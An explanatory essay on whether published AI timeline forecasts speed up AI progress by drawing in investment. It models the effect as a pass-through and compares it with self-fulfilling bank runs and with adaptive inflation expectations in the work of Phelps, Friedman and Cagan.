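# Whether forecasts of AI progress fulfil themselves through investment, compared with inflation expectations

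## AI forecasts, AI investment and the loop between them

An AI timeline forecast is a published estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. These estimates now circulate among investors, company boards and governments, who decide how much money goes into building AI. A forecast of fast progress might therefore help to speed progress up. Economists know something similar from inflation, where the people who expect higher prices also set prices and wages, and so help to bring the higher prices about. The chain would be longer for AI, because it would have to run from a forecast to a spending decision, then to computers and researchers, and then to more capable AI systems.

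### Who makes the forecasts

Most AI timeline forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most paid work at least as well as people can. The exact wording of the question can change the forecast by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers thought it as likely as not that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the same survey asked about the full automation of labour, which sounds like much the same event, the median answer was 2116. A forecast can therefore be said to have shortened only if the same question was asked twice. The researchers' median for machines outperforming humans at every task had been 2060 a year earlier, so that forecast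 did shorten.

Surveys are the most formal source of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the forecasts of a standing panel that includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and "superforecasters", who have exceptional records in predicting world events. Under the panel's demanding definition, an AGI system must be on the market, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. In spring 2026 the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

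Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several sets of forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months and found that both superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated progress, superforecasters most of all. The gap was widest in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve an open problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which its AI had solved.

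Forecasts change faster on forecasting sites than in surveys. On Metaculus, a website that collects probabilities from volunteers and scores them against the outcome, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though its criteria for AGI are easier to meet than most definitions. Sarma and colleagues warn that on sites where people bet real money, somebody with a stake in an AI company may have reason to manipulate prices to influence what others believe about timelines, which would be worth doing only if they thought forecasts affect something.

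Small research groups build explicit models instead of collecting opinions. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, working for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, compared the computing power of the human brain with the computing power likely to be available in future, and arrived at a median of about 2050. The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its dates every few months, sometimes to earlier and sometimes to later. In late 2025 its lead forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for a narrower milestone, the automation of software engineering at an AI company, from late 2029 to mid 2028.

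*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) notes that by April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Unlike survey respondents, company leaders also decide what to spend. Their predictions have been fairly accurate. Todd reckons that someone who expected whatever they promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. Inside knowledge would explain that record, but so would self-fulfilling forecasts, because the companies pay for the work of reaching the results they predict.

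### What AI investment buys

AI investment pays for researchers and engineers, electricity, specialised chips and data centres. The chips do the enormous amount of arithmetic that training an AI model takes, and the data centres house, power and cool them. Chips, data centres and electricity together supply compute, the computing power that developers use to build and run AI systems. By the time Sarma and colleagues wrote, four American technology companies alone were putting more than $300 billion a year into this infrastructure. Ordering chips and putting up buildings takes time, so a forecast that changes minds today can change AI systems only after a lead time, the delay between deciding to invest and having the resulting system in use.

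In this loop, the return on this spending is capability, meaning what AI systems can do, as measured by tests or by the work they complete. Tests quickly become less useful as models improve. When researchers introduced one widely used test covering 57 subjects in 2020, GPT-3, then the best-known model, scored about 43%. Its successor, GPT-4, scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts. Many leading models have since reached the high 80s, where their scores barely differ.

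Forecasters have therefore come to rely on the time horizon, a measure with no ceiling. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gives models tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. An 80% horizon of three hours means that the model succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a person three hours, regardless of how long the model takes. From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the longest 80% horizon reached by any model by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

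Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had used time horizons to predict when AI would take over software engineering at the AI companies. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they concede that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to that event, or whether any finite one would. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement so far and still disagree by years about the date.

AI models have become more capable as developers have trained them with more computing power and data, because each doubling cuts a model's error rate by roughly the same proportion. Developers have relied heavily on this relationship. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the computing power used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024.

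AI progress also depends on more than compute. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Some of these techniques use a lot of compute, such as letting a model work through many intermediate steps before it answers. Others depend more on researchers' ideas, which money buys less reliably than it buys chips.

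### The suspected loop

With these pieces in place, the loop has four steps.

1. A forecast shortens. Someone publishes an earlier date for AGI or a similar milestone, and people with money or scarce skills believe it.
2. Investment rises. Companies and their backers pay for more compute, and more researchers join the field.
3. Progress speeds up. After the lead time, more capable systems appear sooner than they would have done without the extra money and people.
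4. Forecasts shorten again. Forecasters see the new systems and bring their dates forward, and the next round begins.

The effect of progress on forecasts is the easiest part of the loop to observe. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by bringing forward their date for a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. In the update, all the forecasters thought it likely to come in 2027.

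Investment can also bring forecast dates forward before it produces any results. Models like Cotra's take the growth of computing power as an input, so when companies announce more data centres, a forecaster who updates the model gets an earlier date.

But the November episode also shows how easily other effects could be mistaken for this loop. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic, by doing part of the research. AI that helps to build better AI also creates a feedback loop, but that loop could exist without any published forecasts. Results may also attract money directly. An investor who watches a model do three hours of skilled work can see its commercial potential without a survey of experts. If that investor then spends more while forecasters respond to the same result by predicting earlier dates, forecasts and investment will change together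 even though neither affects the other.

### RAND's claim of reflexivity

Sarma and colleagues argue that AI forecasts affect the events they predict, which they call "reflexivity". They write that optimistic forecasts "drive funding, attract talent, and signal regulatory urgency", which may speed up development. Pessimistic forecasts may slow it down by reducing investment or encouraging complacency. They do not think this is necessarily bad, since a shared forecast can help companies and governments plan together. Their example is Moore's law, an observation about the progress of computer chips that the chip industry turned into a timetable.

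In their passage on reflexivity, Sarma and colleagues state as fact that optimistic forecasts draw in money and people, but say only that such forecasts "may" affect the speed of development. They cite no study for the effect on funding and talent. They also do not estimate how much money follows a given change in forecasts, or how much sooner anything arrives as a result, so the passage does not show whether the loop is strong or weak. Their review is a synthesis of published forecasting work and does not set out to produce such estimates.

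In the same review, Sarma and colleagues observe that the companies with the largest investments often have the boldest timelines, so the forecasts and the spending reinforce each other and neither confirms the other. This fits the loop, but the review also gives reasons to doubt that forecasts drive investment. A company may spend heavily without believing that AGI is near, because it would be catastrophic for a rival to get there first. The richest technology companies may also have few other places to put so much capital. In either case, investment could stay high even after forecasts of AGI's arrival moved later.

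It is also uncertain whether a forecast speeds up AI development or slows it down. Regulatory urgency is an odd item in a list of things that speed development up, because regulators can also slow it down. Lifland and colleagues published their 2027 date with a plea to pause frontier AI development or substantially slow it, and they made the date conditional on no such slowdown. An investor could read their post as a reason to buy chips, while a legislator could read it as a reason to restrict them. If the legislator's response were stronger, the forecast would help make itself false.

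If forecasts of AI progress raise investment, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because investment feeds back into the compute-based models and the headlines that survey respondents read. Sarma and colleagues treat the general shift towards earlier dates as a fairly robust signal. They reason that surveys, forecasting sites and compute-based models have all moved the same way independently, and they also give capital investment a high rating. If the loop is real, these signals partly depend on one another.

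### Why compare AI with inflation

Inflation is the best-studied case of a forecast influencing what it predicts. Researchers have asked households and professional forecasters for decades what inflation they expect, and statistical agencies publish the actual rate every month, so economists can compare the two and estimate how strongly one affects the other. There is no comparable data for AI. AGI will arrive only once, if at all, and until then no forecast of its date can be checked against the outcome. But economists also treat the influence of inflation expectations as a quantity, which may be large in one period and small in another. Treating the influence of AI forecasts the same way can turn RAND's general remark into a claim that evidence could refute.

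The pass-through is how far an outcome moves when the forecast of it moves by one unit, all else held fixed. Suppose that everyone who forecasts AGI brought the date forward by twelve months because of an error that nobody noticed. Some extra money would probably flow into AI. If that money brought AGI forward by a week, the pass-through would be about 0.02, and reflexivity would be real but of little consequence. If it brought AGI forward by ten months, the pass-through would be above 0.8, and the forecast would have largely fulfilled itself. RAND's statement is compatible with both, so it leaves the size of the effect open.

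## What makes a forecast self-fulfilling

A forecast is self-fulfilling if it came true because people acted on it and would have been false if they had not. A forecast can have a large effect and still turn out wrong, or come true without having had any effect. We can eventually observe whether a forecast came true, but not what would have happened if nobody had believed it.

### A run on a bank

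The sociologist Robert Merton named the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and explained it with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is financially sound until a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its debts. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the growing queue frightens more people into joining. No bank holds enough cash to repay everybody at once, so by the end of the second day the bank is insolvent.

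Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads to new behaviour "which makes the originally false conception come true". The falsehood is easy to miss afterwards, because whoever started the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof of having been right. Merton called the result a "reign of error". He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict. In a footnote he named the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that makes it fail and is more commonly called a self-defeating forecast.

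Merton believed that governments could stop a forecast from fulfilling itself. Deposit insurance is an example, because depositors who know they will get their money back have no reason to rush to withdraw it. In the years around the crash of 1929, an average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations. After the government began to insure deposits and passed other banking laws, the average fell to 28 a year over the next twelve years.

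Later evidence weakens his example. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) reviews statistical studies of American bank runs and concludes that a run could force a sound bank to suspend withdrawals temporarily, but that there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the banks that failed differed from the survivors before the panic began. Large depositors knew more about a bank's finances, and their confidence helped solvent banks survive. Many of the people who queued at failing banks may therefore have been right that those banks were unsound.

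Biggs also adds a condition to Merton's definition: somebody involved must misunderstand what has happened. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to do so, and the expectation comes true, but no driver thinks the roads themselves require it. Biggs therefore counts this as a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy. The condition matters little for measuring the effect of AI forecasts, since an investor's money buys the same chips whether or not the investor understands that investing helps make the forecast come true.

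### Whether a forecaster can allow for the forecast's own effect

The economist Oskar Morgenstern held in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself, according to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). This might suggest that if people react to a published forecast, it can be correct only by luck. Adjusting the forecast to allow for the reaction does not obviously help, because people will then react to the adjusted forecast.

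Two papers answered him in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon dealt with election polls, which can draw voters towards either the leading candidate or the one who is behind. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which the forecaster keeps secret and which therefore change nothing. They asked when a public prediction could still come true after people had reacted to it.

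Their argument needs only a pencil and a square. Applied to Simon's election, it goes like this:

1. For every vote share that a pollster might publish, there is some share that the candidate would then actually receive. Both numbers lie between 0% and 100%.
2. Draw a square, with the published share along the bottom and the resulting share up the side. Then draw the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Wherever a point lies on the diagonal, the published share and the actual share are equal.
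3. At the left edge the pollster publishes 0%. The candidate cannot receive less than that, so the curve of results starts on the diagonal or above it.
4. At the right edge the pollster publishes 100%. The candidate cannot receive more than that, so the curve ends on the diagonal or below it.
5. If a small change in the published share never makes the result jump, the curve has no gaps, and it must meet the diagonal somewhere. A pollster who publishes the share at that point will be right.

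If publishing a forecast of 50% would produce 52%, for example, and publishing 60% would produce 56%, then publishing some figure in between would produce that same figure. Mathematicians call that figure a fixed point.

Without the condition about jumps, there may be no forecast that would come true if published. Suppose a parliament will ban AI development, and so delay AGI until 2060, if experts publish any date before 2040. If they publish 2040 or later, the parliament does nothing and AGI arrives in 2035. No date the experts could publish would come true.

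Even where a correct public forecast exists, the argument gives no method for finding it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know every relationship in the model, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question from a single market to a whole economy under uncertainty. In that setting, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

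Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, is more optimistic about finding such forecasts. He proves that a forecaster who can repeatedly publish a prediction, observe the result and adjust can learn to make predictions that match outcomes on average. This works even if a small change in the forecast can make the response jump, because the forecaster may choose at random among several predictions. But Perdomo also shows that predictions can match outcomes perfectly on average while explaining none of the variation in them, so a good match does not prove that the forecaster has any insight. His method is also of little use for forecasting the arrival of AGI, which will not provide repeated outcomes to learn from.

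### The formula

The curve in the square can have almost any shape, but a straight line is enough for comparing AI with inflation:

outcome = *a* + *g* × forecast

Here *a* is what would happen anyway, and *g* is the pass-through. Economists have long used equations of this kind. *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics* (Evans and McGough, 2020) begins with a market for a perishable good, whose producers must decide how much to make before they know the price. The eventual price depends on the price they expected, with a negative *g*. A simple model of money and prices in *Adaptive Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the same equation, with *g* between 0 and 1.

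To apply the formula to AI, suppose everybody has made plans assuming AGI will arrive in 2050, and count both the forecast and the outcome in years before 2050. If people keep to those plans, AGI will arrive in 2044, so *a* is 6. The table gives the arrival date for four published forecasts and three values of *g*. All the numbers are invented.

| Published forecast | Arrival if *g* = 0 | Arrival if *g* = 0.4 | Arrival if *g* = −0.4 |
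|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 2044 | 2044 | 2044 |
| 2045 | 2044 | 2042 | 2046 |
| 2040 | 2044 | 2040 | 2048 |
| 2035 | 2044 | 2038 | 2050 |

**When *g* is 0**, the forecast does not affect the outcome, as with eclipses and Merton's comet. The outcome is always *a*, so the only correct forecast is the one a well-informed forecaster would have made in private.

**When *g* is between 0 and 1**, the forecast moves the outcome part of the way. Someone who publishes 2035 in the example is nine years too early about what would have happened anyway, but people react and AGI arrives in 2038, so the forecast misses by only three years. Exactly one forecast comes true. To find it, call the forecast *F* and require the outcome to equal it:

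*F* = *a* + *g* × *F*, so *F* = *a* / (1 − *g*)

With *a* at 6 and *g* at 0.4, the one correct date to publish is 6 / 0.6 = 10 years before 2050, or 2040. If the forecaster published the private forecast of 2044, it would be wrong, because the reaction would bring AGI forward to 2041. The correct date also depends on how many people believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera's point implies. If half as many believed it and *g* fell to 0.2, the correct date would move from 2040 to the middle of 2042.

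If the forecaster keeps revising the forecast, each time publishing the outcome that the last one would have produced, the remaining error is multiplied by *g* at every step. Here *g* is 0.4, so the error falls from 4 years to 1.6 and then to 0.64, and the forecasts soon settle. They would take far longer to settle if *g* were 0.95.

**When *g* is 1 and *a* is 0**, the outcome is whatever people expect, so any forecast comes true. Inflation can come close to this case when people who expect prices to rise by 5% raise their own prices and wages by about 5%. If *a* is 1 instead, people who expect 5 get 6, people who expect 6 get 7, and no forecast is right.

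Laboratory experiments show how people forecast when *g* is just below 1. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which six people predicted a price in each of 50 rounds and earned more the more accurate they were. Their average prediction largely determined the price. In one version *g* was 20/21, or about 0.95, and in the other it was −20/21. The experimenters chose *a* so that the only self-consistent price was 60 in both versions.

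Suppose that all six participants predict 70, which is ten too high. The price is then about 69.5 with the positive *g*, which makes the forecasts look almost perfect, and about 50.5 with the negative *g*, which makes the mistake obvious. In experiments of this kind, people in markets with negative feedback have kept prices close to the self-consistent value, while people in markets with positive feedback have tended to follow trends and have often produced bubbles. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues replaced the participants with the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, prices again approached 60 quickly in the negative version and slowly in the positive one. With positive feedback, forecasters can therefore share a large error and still have an excellent record, as in Merton's reign of error.

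**When *g* is above 1**, small errors grow. If *g* is 1.2 and *a* is −2, a forecast of 10 comes true, but a forecast of 11 produces an outcome of 11.2. If people then expect 11.2, the next outcome is 11.44. Machine learning has a similar result for models that retrain on data their own predictions have changed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out a theorem that repeated retraining settles on one stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. For a simple forecast of a single number, this means *g* must be between −1 and 1. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes in a survey of the field that retraining is not guaranteed to settle beyond that limit.

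No real process can follow a straight line with a *g* above 1 for long. A bank run is better drawn as an S-shaped curve. If depositors expect only a few withdrawals, most of them leave their money in the bank. In the middle of the curve, each additional expected withdrawal leads to more than one actual withdrawal. The curve then flattens again because nobody is left to withdraw. Near both ends, it meets the diagonal, where expected and actual withdrawals are equal. Either "the bank is safe" or "the bank will fail" can therefore come true, and a rumour can move depositors from the first expectation to the second. For AI, a *g* above 1 would mean that bringing the forecast forward by a year brought AGI forward by more than a year.

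**When *g* is below 0**, a forecast pushes the outcome in the opposite direction. For example, drivers who hear that a road will be clear switch to it and fill it up. In the last column of the table, early forecasts alarm legislators, who slow AI development, and the forecast of 2035 delays AGI until 2050. The one forecast that still comes true is late 2045, which is 6 / 1.4, or about 4.3, years before 2050. If *g* is below −1, each correction to the forecast overshoots by more than the last. Someone who publishes an early date as a warning may hope that *g* is negative and the forecast proves wrong.

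Investors and legislators can react to the same forecast, so the *g* for AI is the sum of their effects. If investors' reactions contribute 0.4 and legislators' contribute −0.3, *g* is 0.1. A small *g* could therefore result from two strong effects that mostly cancel out.

### What can be mistaken for self-fulfilment

Biggs proposes distinguishing a self-fulfilling belief from an accurate one by changing only the belief and checking whether the outcome changes. For a forecast, this means asking whether the result would have been different if the same people had received a different forecast but had the same technology, money and other information.

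Experimenters can sometimes answer this directly. In a study that Biggs describes, researchers ran a website where people could listen to and download songs, then secretly reversed the popularity ranking. The least popular songs gained listeners and the most popular ones lost them, so the false belief had an effect. Over time, though, the very best songs climbed back up, as they would if *g* were well below 1 and *a* were strong. Nobody can run such an experiment on AGI. The nearest substitute is what Biggs calls a natural experiment, in which people acted on a belief now known to have been false.

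Without an experiment, at least four other things can look like self-fulfilment.

*A forecast that was right anyway.* A forecaster announces in January that an AI system will pass a certain accountancy exam by June, and in June one does. The developer had finished training the system in December and was only waiting for the exam date. The system would have passed in June even if the forecaster had predicted a pass in five years' time, so *g* is 0 and the forecaster estimated *a* correctly. Cases like this are common, which is why people whose forecasts did fulfil themselves readily assume that they would have been right anyway.

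A forecast can look self-fulfilling when the same news changes both the forecast and investment. Suppose a chip designer finds a way to halve the cost of training AI models. Forecasters read the news and bring their dates forward by two years. A month later, investors who read the same news double their spending, and more capable systems soon follow. A self-fulfilling forecast would produce the same order of events. To tell the two cases apart, one has to ask how much the investors would have spent if the chip had appeared but the forecasts had not changed. If they would have spent just as much, the forecasts had no effect.

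*Amplification of a real change.* This case is harder because the forecast does have an effect. A laboratory discovers a training method that would bring AGI forward by one year even if no forecaster heard of it. Forecasters do hear of it and bring their dates forward, which attracts more money. With a *g* of 0.4, and forecasts that fully allow for their own effect, AGI arrives 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67, years sooner. The discovery accounts for one year of this and the forecasts for the other eight months. Merton's definition does not cover this case, since the forecasters were responding to something true. The test for self-fulfilment is what would have happened if they had moved their dates without any discovery. If they had brought them forward by a year because of a spreadsheet mistake, AGI would have come about five months sooner, which would be partial self-fulfilment. The same *g*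 produces both effects, so evidence of amplification is also evidence that a false forecast could partly fulfil itself.

Some statements that sound like forecasts are plans, in which a company announces a target and then works towards it. For example, an AI company declares that by the end of next year its system will do a month's bookkeeping without help, then puts 500 engineers on the project and succeeds. If the system would have arrived on the same day with the same plan and budget but no public announcement, the announcement had no pass-through. If the announcement also brought in new investors, whose money made the system arrive six months sooner, those six months count as pass-through.

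In the last case, a forecast may still have helped to make itself true, because companies choose their targets partly by what they think is possible. Months before the company announced anything, its managers may have chosen bookkeeping only because they had read a forecast that AI would soon be able to do it. If they had expected it to take ten years, they would probably have given the 500 engineers something else to do.

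## How adaptive expectations carry inflation forward

The formula *outcome = a + g × forecast* takes the forecast as given. Following inflation from one year to the next also requires a rule for how people form their next forecast. The simplest is adaptive expectations, in which people move their forecast part of the way towards what has just happened. If people forecast this way, one year of high inflation can keep inflation high long after the original cause has gone.

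### From expected inflation to actual inflation

Firms and workers change prices and wages only occasionally, so each time they have to guess how other prices will move before the next change. Suppose a bakery and its staff expect prices in general to rise by 5% over the coming year.

1. The staff ask for 5% more pay, because anything less would buy them less than they can afford now.
2. The bakery agrees, because it expects rival employers to pay 5% more too.
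3. To cover the higher cost of wages and flour, the bakery charges 5% more for bread.
4. Thousands of other firms do the same, and inflation comes out at 5%.
5. The bakery and its staff see that they were right, and they expect 5% again next year.

Nobody in this story wants inflation, but a firm that kept its prices down on its own would lose money.

This loop explains why inflation continues, but not how it starts. In *The Role of Monetary Policy*, the American economist Milton Friedman (1968) described one way it can start. In his example, prices have been stable, and the central bank tries to hold unemployment down to 3% by creating money faster. People spend more. Firms and workers set current prices and wages when they expected no inflation, so at first firms mostly increase output and hiring. Prices then rise ahead of wages, and workers discover that their pay buys less than they expected.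 They ask for bigger raises, and unemployment climbs back towards its old level even though the central bank is still creating money at the faster rate. To keep unemployment at 3%, the bank would have to speed up again. Friedman guessed that the initial effects would last two to five years and that full adjustment would take a couple of decades.

His argument contradicted the usual reading of the Phillips curve, a statistical relationship in which lower unemployment goes with higher inflation. Many economists had treated the curve as a menu from which a government could pick a permanent combination. Edmund Phelps, working at about the same time as Friedman, put the correction into an equation, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Edmund Phelps's Contributions to Macroeconomics* (2006) sets out:

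inflation = *f*(unemployment) + expected inflation

Economists call this the expectations-augmented Phillips curve. The term *f*(unemployment) is the pressure that demand puts on prices. It is positive when unemployment is below an equilibrium rate, zero at that rate, and negative above it. At any level of unemployment, an extra percentage point of expected inflation adds a full point to actual inflation. Phelps's equation is therefore the general formula with *a* equal to *f*(unemployment) and a pass-through of 1.

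### The updating rule

Phelps assumed that people form their expectations adaptively:

new expectation = old expectation + θ × (actual inflation − old expectation)

The bracket holds the last forecast error, and θ (theta) is the share of it that people correct. If θ is 0.5, someone who expected 2% and saw 4% will now expect 3%. They would expect 4% if θ were 1, and would keep expecting 2% whatever happened if θ were 0. Applied year after year, the rule produces an average of all past inflation in which recent years count most. If θ is 0.5, last year has a weight of a half, the year before a quarter, and the year before that an eighth.

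Suppose everybody expects 2% inflation and a surge in demand adds 2 points to it for one year. The table shows what happens when θ is 0.5, for two values of the pass-through, *g*.

| Year | Expected, *g* = 1 | Actual, *g* = 1 | Expected, *g* = 0.5 | Actual, *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (surge) | 2% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% | 2.75% | 2.38% |
| 4 | 3% | 3% | 2.56% | 2.28% |
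| 5 | 3% | 3% | 2.42% | 2.21% |

With full pass-through, inflation doesn't return to 2% without a slump. The surge pushes expectations up to 3%, and in the second year firms raise prices by 3% only because they expect 3% inflation. Their forecasts are then correct, so they have no reason to revise them. If weak demand in a slump took 2 points off inflation for a year, inflation would drop to 1% and expectations would return to 2%. Friedman gave the example of Brazil, where people had come to expect prices to rise by more than 75% a year. When the government brought the rate down to about 45%, unemployment rose sharply because wages were still rising faster than prices.

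In the columns where *g* is 0.5, firms base half of each price rise on the inflation they expect and half on the central bank's 2% target. The target is an anchor, which is something that holds an outcome or an expectation near a fixed value when forecasts move. Expectations again rise to 3% after the surge, but inflation in the second year is only 2.5%. People see that their forecast was too high and lower it to 2.75%. From then on, a quarter of the excess over the target disappears every year.

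The general rule takes three steps to derive. Call the gap between expected inflation and the target *x*.

1. Once the surge is over, actual inflation exceeds the target by *g* × *x*.
2. People expected it to exceed the target by *x*, so they were too high by (1 − *g*) × *x*.
3. They correct a share θ of that error, which leaves *x* − θ(1 − *g*) × *x*.

Each year the gap is therefore 1 − θ(1 − *g*) times its size the year before. With both θ and *g* at 0.5, this persistence factor is 0.75, and the gap halves in about two and a half years. With *g* at 0.9 the factor is 0.95, and halving takes more than thirteen years. With *g* at 1 the factor is also 1, and the gap never closes. If θ is 1, the factor equals *g*, as with the forecaster who always publishes the outcome that the last forecast would have produced.

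The speed at which people learn, θ, affects only the timing of the extra inflation, and the total depends on the pass-through, *g*. If θ were 0.2 in the example, the surge would raise expectations by just 0.4 points, and that smaller gap would then shrink by a tenth each year instead of a quarter. The extra inflation over all later years would still add up to 2 points. Including the surge itself, prices end up about 2 / (1 − *g*) per cent higher than they would have been without it, which is 4% when *g* is 0.5 and 20% when *g* is 0.9.

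### Cagan's model of hyperinflation

In 1956 Phillip Cagan used the same updating rule to study hyperinflation, which he defined as prices rising by more than 50% a month. In his model expectations affect prices through the money people hold, and wage bargains play no part. Cash loses value when prices rise, so people who expect more inflation try to hold less of it and spend it sooner. Prices go up as a result, even if the government has printed nothing new. A lecture by the teaching project QuantEcon, QuantEcon's *Monetarist Theory of Price Levels with Adaptive Expectations*, gives the relationship as

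log of prices = log of the money supply + α × expected inflation

where α (alpha) measures how strongly people react. If α is 5, one more percentage point of expected inflation makes people cut the purchasing power they hold in money by about 5%, and prices rise by about 5%.

The danger is easy to see. People expect more inflation and get rid of their money, prices jump, and people take the jump as a sign of more inflation to come. Whether this dies down or runs away depends on α and on how fast people update. QuantEcon describes updating with λ (lambda), the weight that people keep on their old expectation, so λ is 1 − θ. When the money supply grows at a steady rate, any departure of inflation from that rate is multiplied in each period by

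(λ − α(1 − λ)) / (1 − α(1 − λ))

The model is stable if this coefficient lies between −1 and 1.

With α = 5 and λ = 0.9, the coefficient is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. If the government has stopped printing money but people still expect 1% inflation per period, their reluctance to hold money keeps prices about 5% higher than they would otherwise be. In the next period they expect only 0.8%, which keeps prices just 4% higher, so prices fall by about 1%. That fall lowers expected inflation further, toward zero.

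With α = 12 and the same λ, the coefficient is (0.9 − 1.2) / (1 − 1.2), or 1.5. When people expect 1% inflation, prices are now about 12% higher than if they expected none. In the next period people expect 1.5%, prices are 18% higher, and inflation has been about 6%. After that they expect 2.25%, and inflation is about 9%. Prices rise faster each period even though the money supply hasn't changed. If λ is 0.9, the model becomes unstable once α exceeds 9.5.

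Cagan estimated these quantities for seven hyperinflations and found that they generally met the stability condition. Expectations had amplified the inflations but would not have kept them going if governments had stopped printing money. *Budget Deficits, Stability, and the Monetary Dynamics of Hyperinflation* (Kiguel, 1989) quotes Cagan as saying that nothing rules out inflations that generate themselves, but "so far they have just not been observed".

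*The Ends of Four Big Inflations* (Sargent 1982) collects figures for central Europe after the First World War that give an idea of how much the flight from money added to the rise in prices. If people had kept holding the same purchasing power in cash, and output had not changed, prices would have risen in proportion to the money supply. The last column divides the rise in prices by the rise in money.

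| Country | Period | Money multiplied by | Prices multiplied by | Prices ÷ money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | January 1921 to August 1922 | 39 | 110 | 2.8 |
| Hungary | January 1922 to April 1924 | 85 | 263 | 3.1 |
| Poland | January 1922 to December 1923 | 523 | 2,402 | 4.6 |
| Germany | January 1922 to July 1923 | 378 | 2,038 | 5.4 |

Germany's fivefold rise in prices was small compared with the 378-fold growth in its money supply, though it would have been a catastrophe in any normal economy.

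One weakness in Cagan's conclusion is that he treated money growth as independent of inflation, which Kiguel disputes. Governments printed money to cover their budget deficits, and inflation made the deficits worse because taxes lost much of their value between assessment and payment. Sargent thinks this partly explains why German tax revenue shrank in 1923. Expectations of inflation could therefore also fulfil themselves indirectly. People who expected inflation would get rid of their money, which would raise prices, shrink tax revenue and lead the government to print more. Cagan's test shows that the direct effect through people's cash holdings was not explosive, but not whether this indirect effect was.

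### The objection from rational expectations

Suppose the central bank in the earlier example gives demand the same 2-point push every year, and pass-through is full. Inflation runs at 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%, while people who follow the updating rule with θ at 0.5 expect 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Their forecasts will stay 2 points too low for as long as the policy lasts. Economists call this result accelerationist, and it depends on people never noticing a mistake that costs them money every year.

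John Muth had proposed an alternative, rational expectations, in 1961. Under it, people use all the information available to them, and their forecasts match those of the economic model that describes them. Hall and Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, recount how Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent brought the idea into the debate about inflation in the early 1970s. Sargent explained it with American football, in which a team has four attempts to advance the ball ten yards and often kicks it away on the last. If the league cut the number to three, a sensible fan would expect teams to kick on the third. A fan who relied on past games would not, because teams had rarely done so before. Similarly, when people hear that an opponent of inflation has taken over the central bank, years of past inflation are a poor guide to what the bank will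 do next.

In the worked example, where *g* is 0.5, rational expectations would remove the persistence. After the surge, people would know that inflation will be half the 2% target plus half the rate they expect. Only a forecast of 2% is consistent with that rule, so inflation would return to 2% in the second year instead of gradually. This forecast is the fixed point that Grunberg and Modigliani looked for, but here the public works it out for itself.

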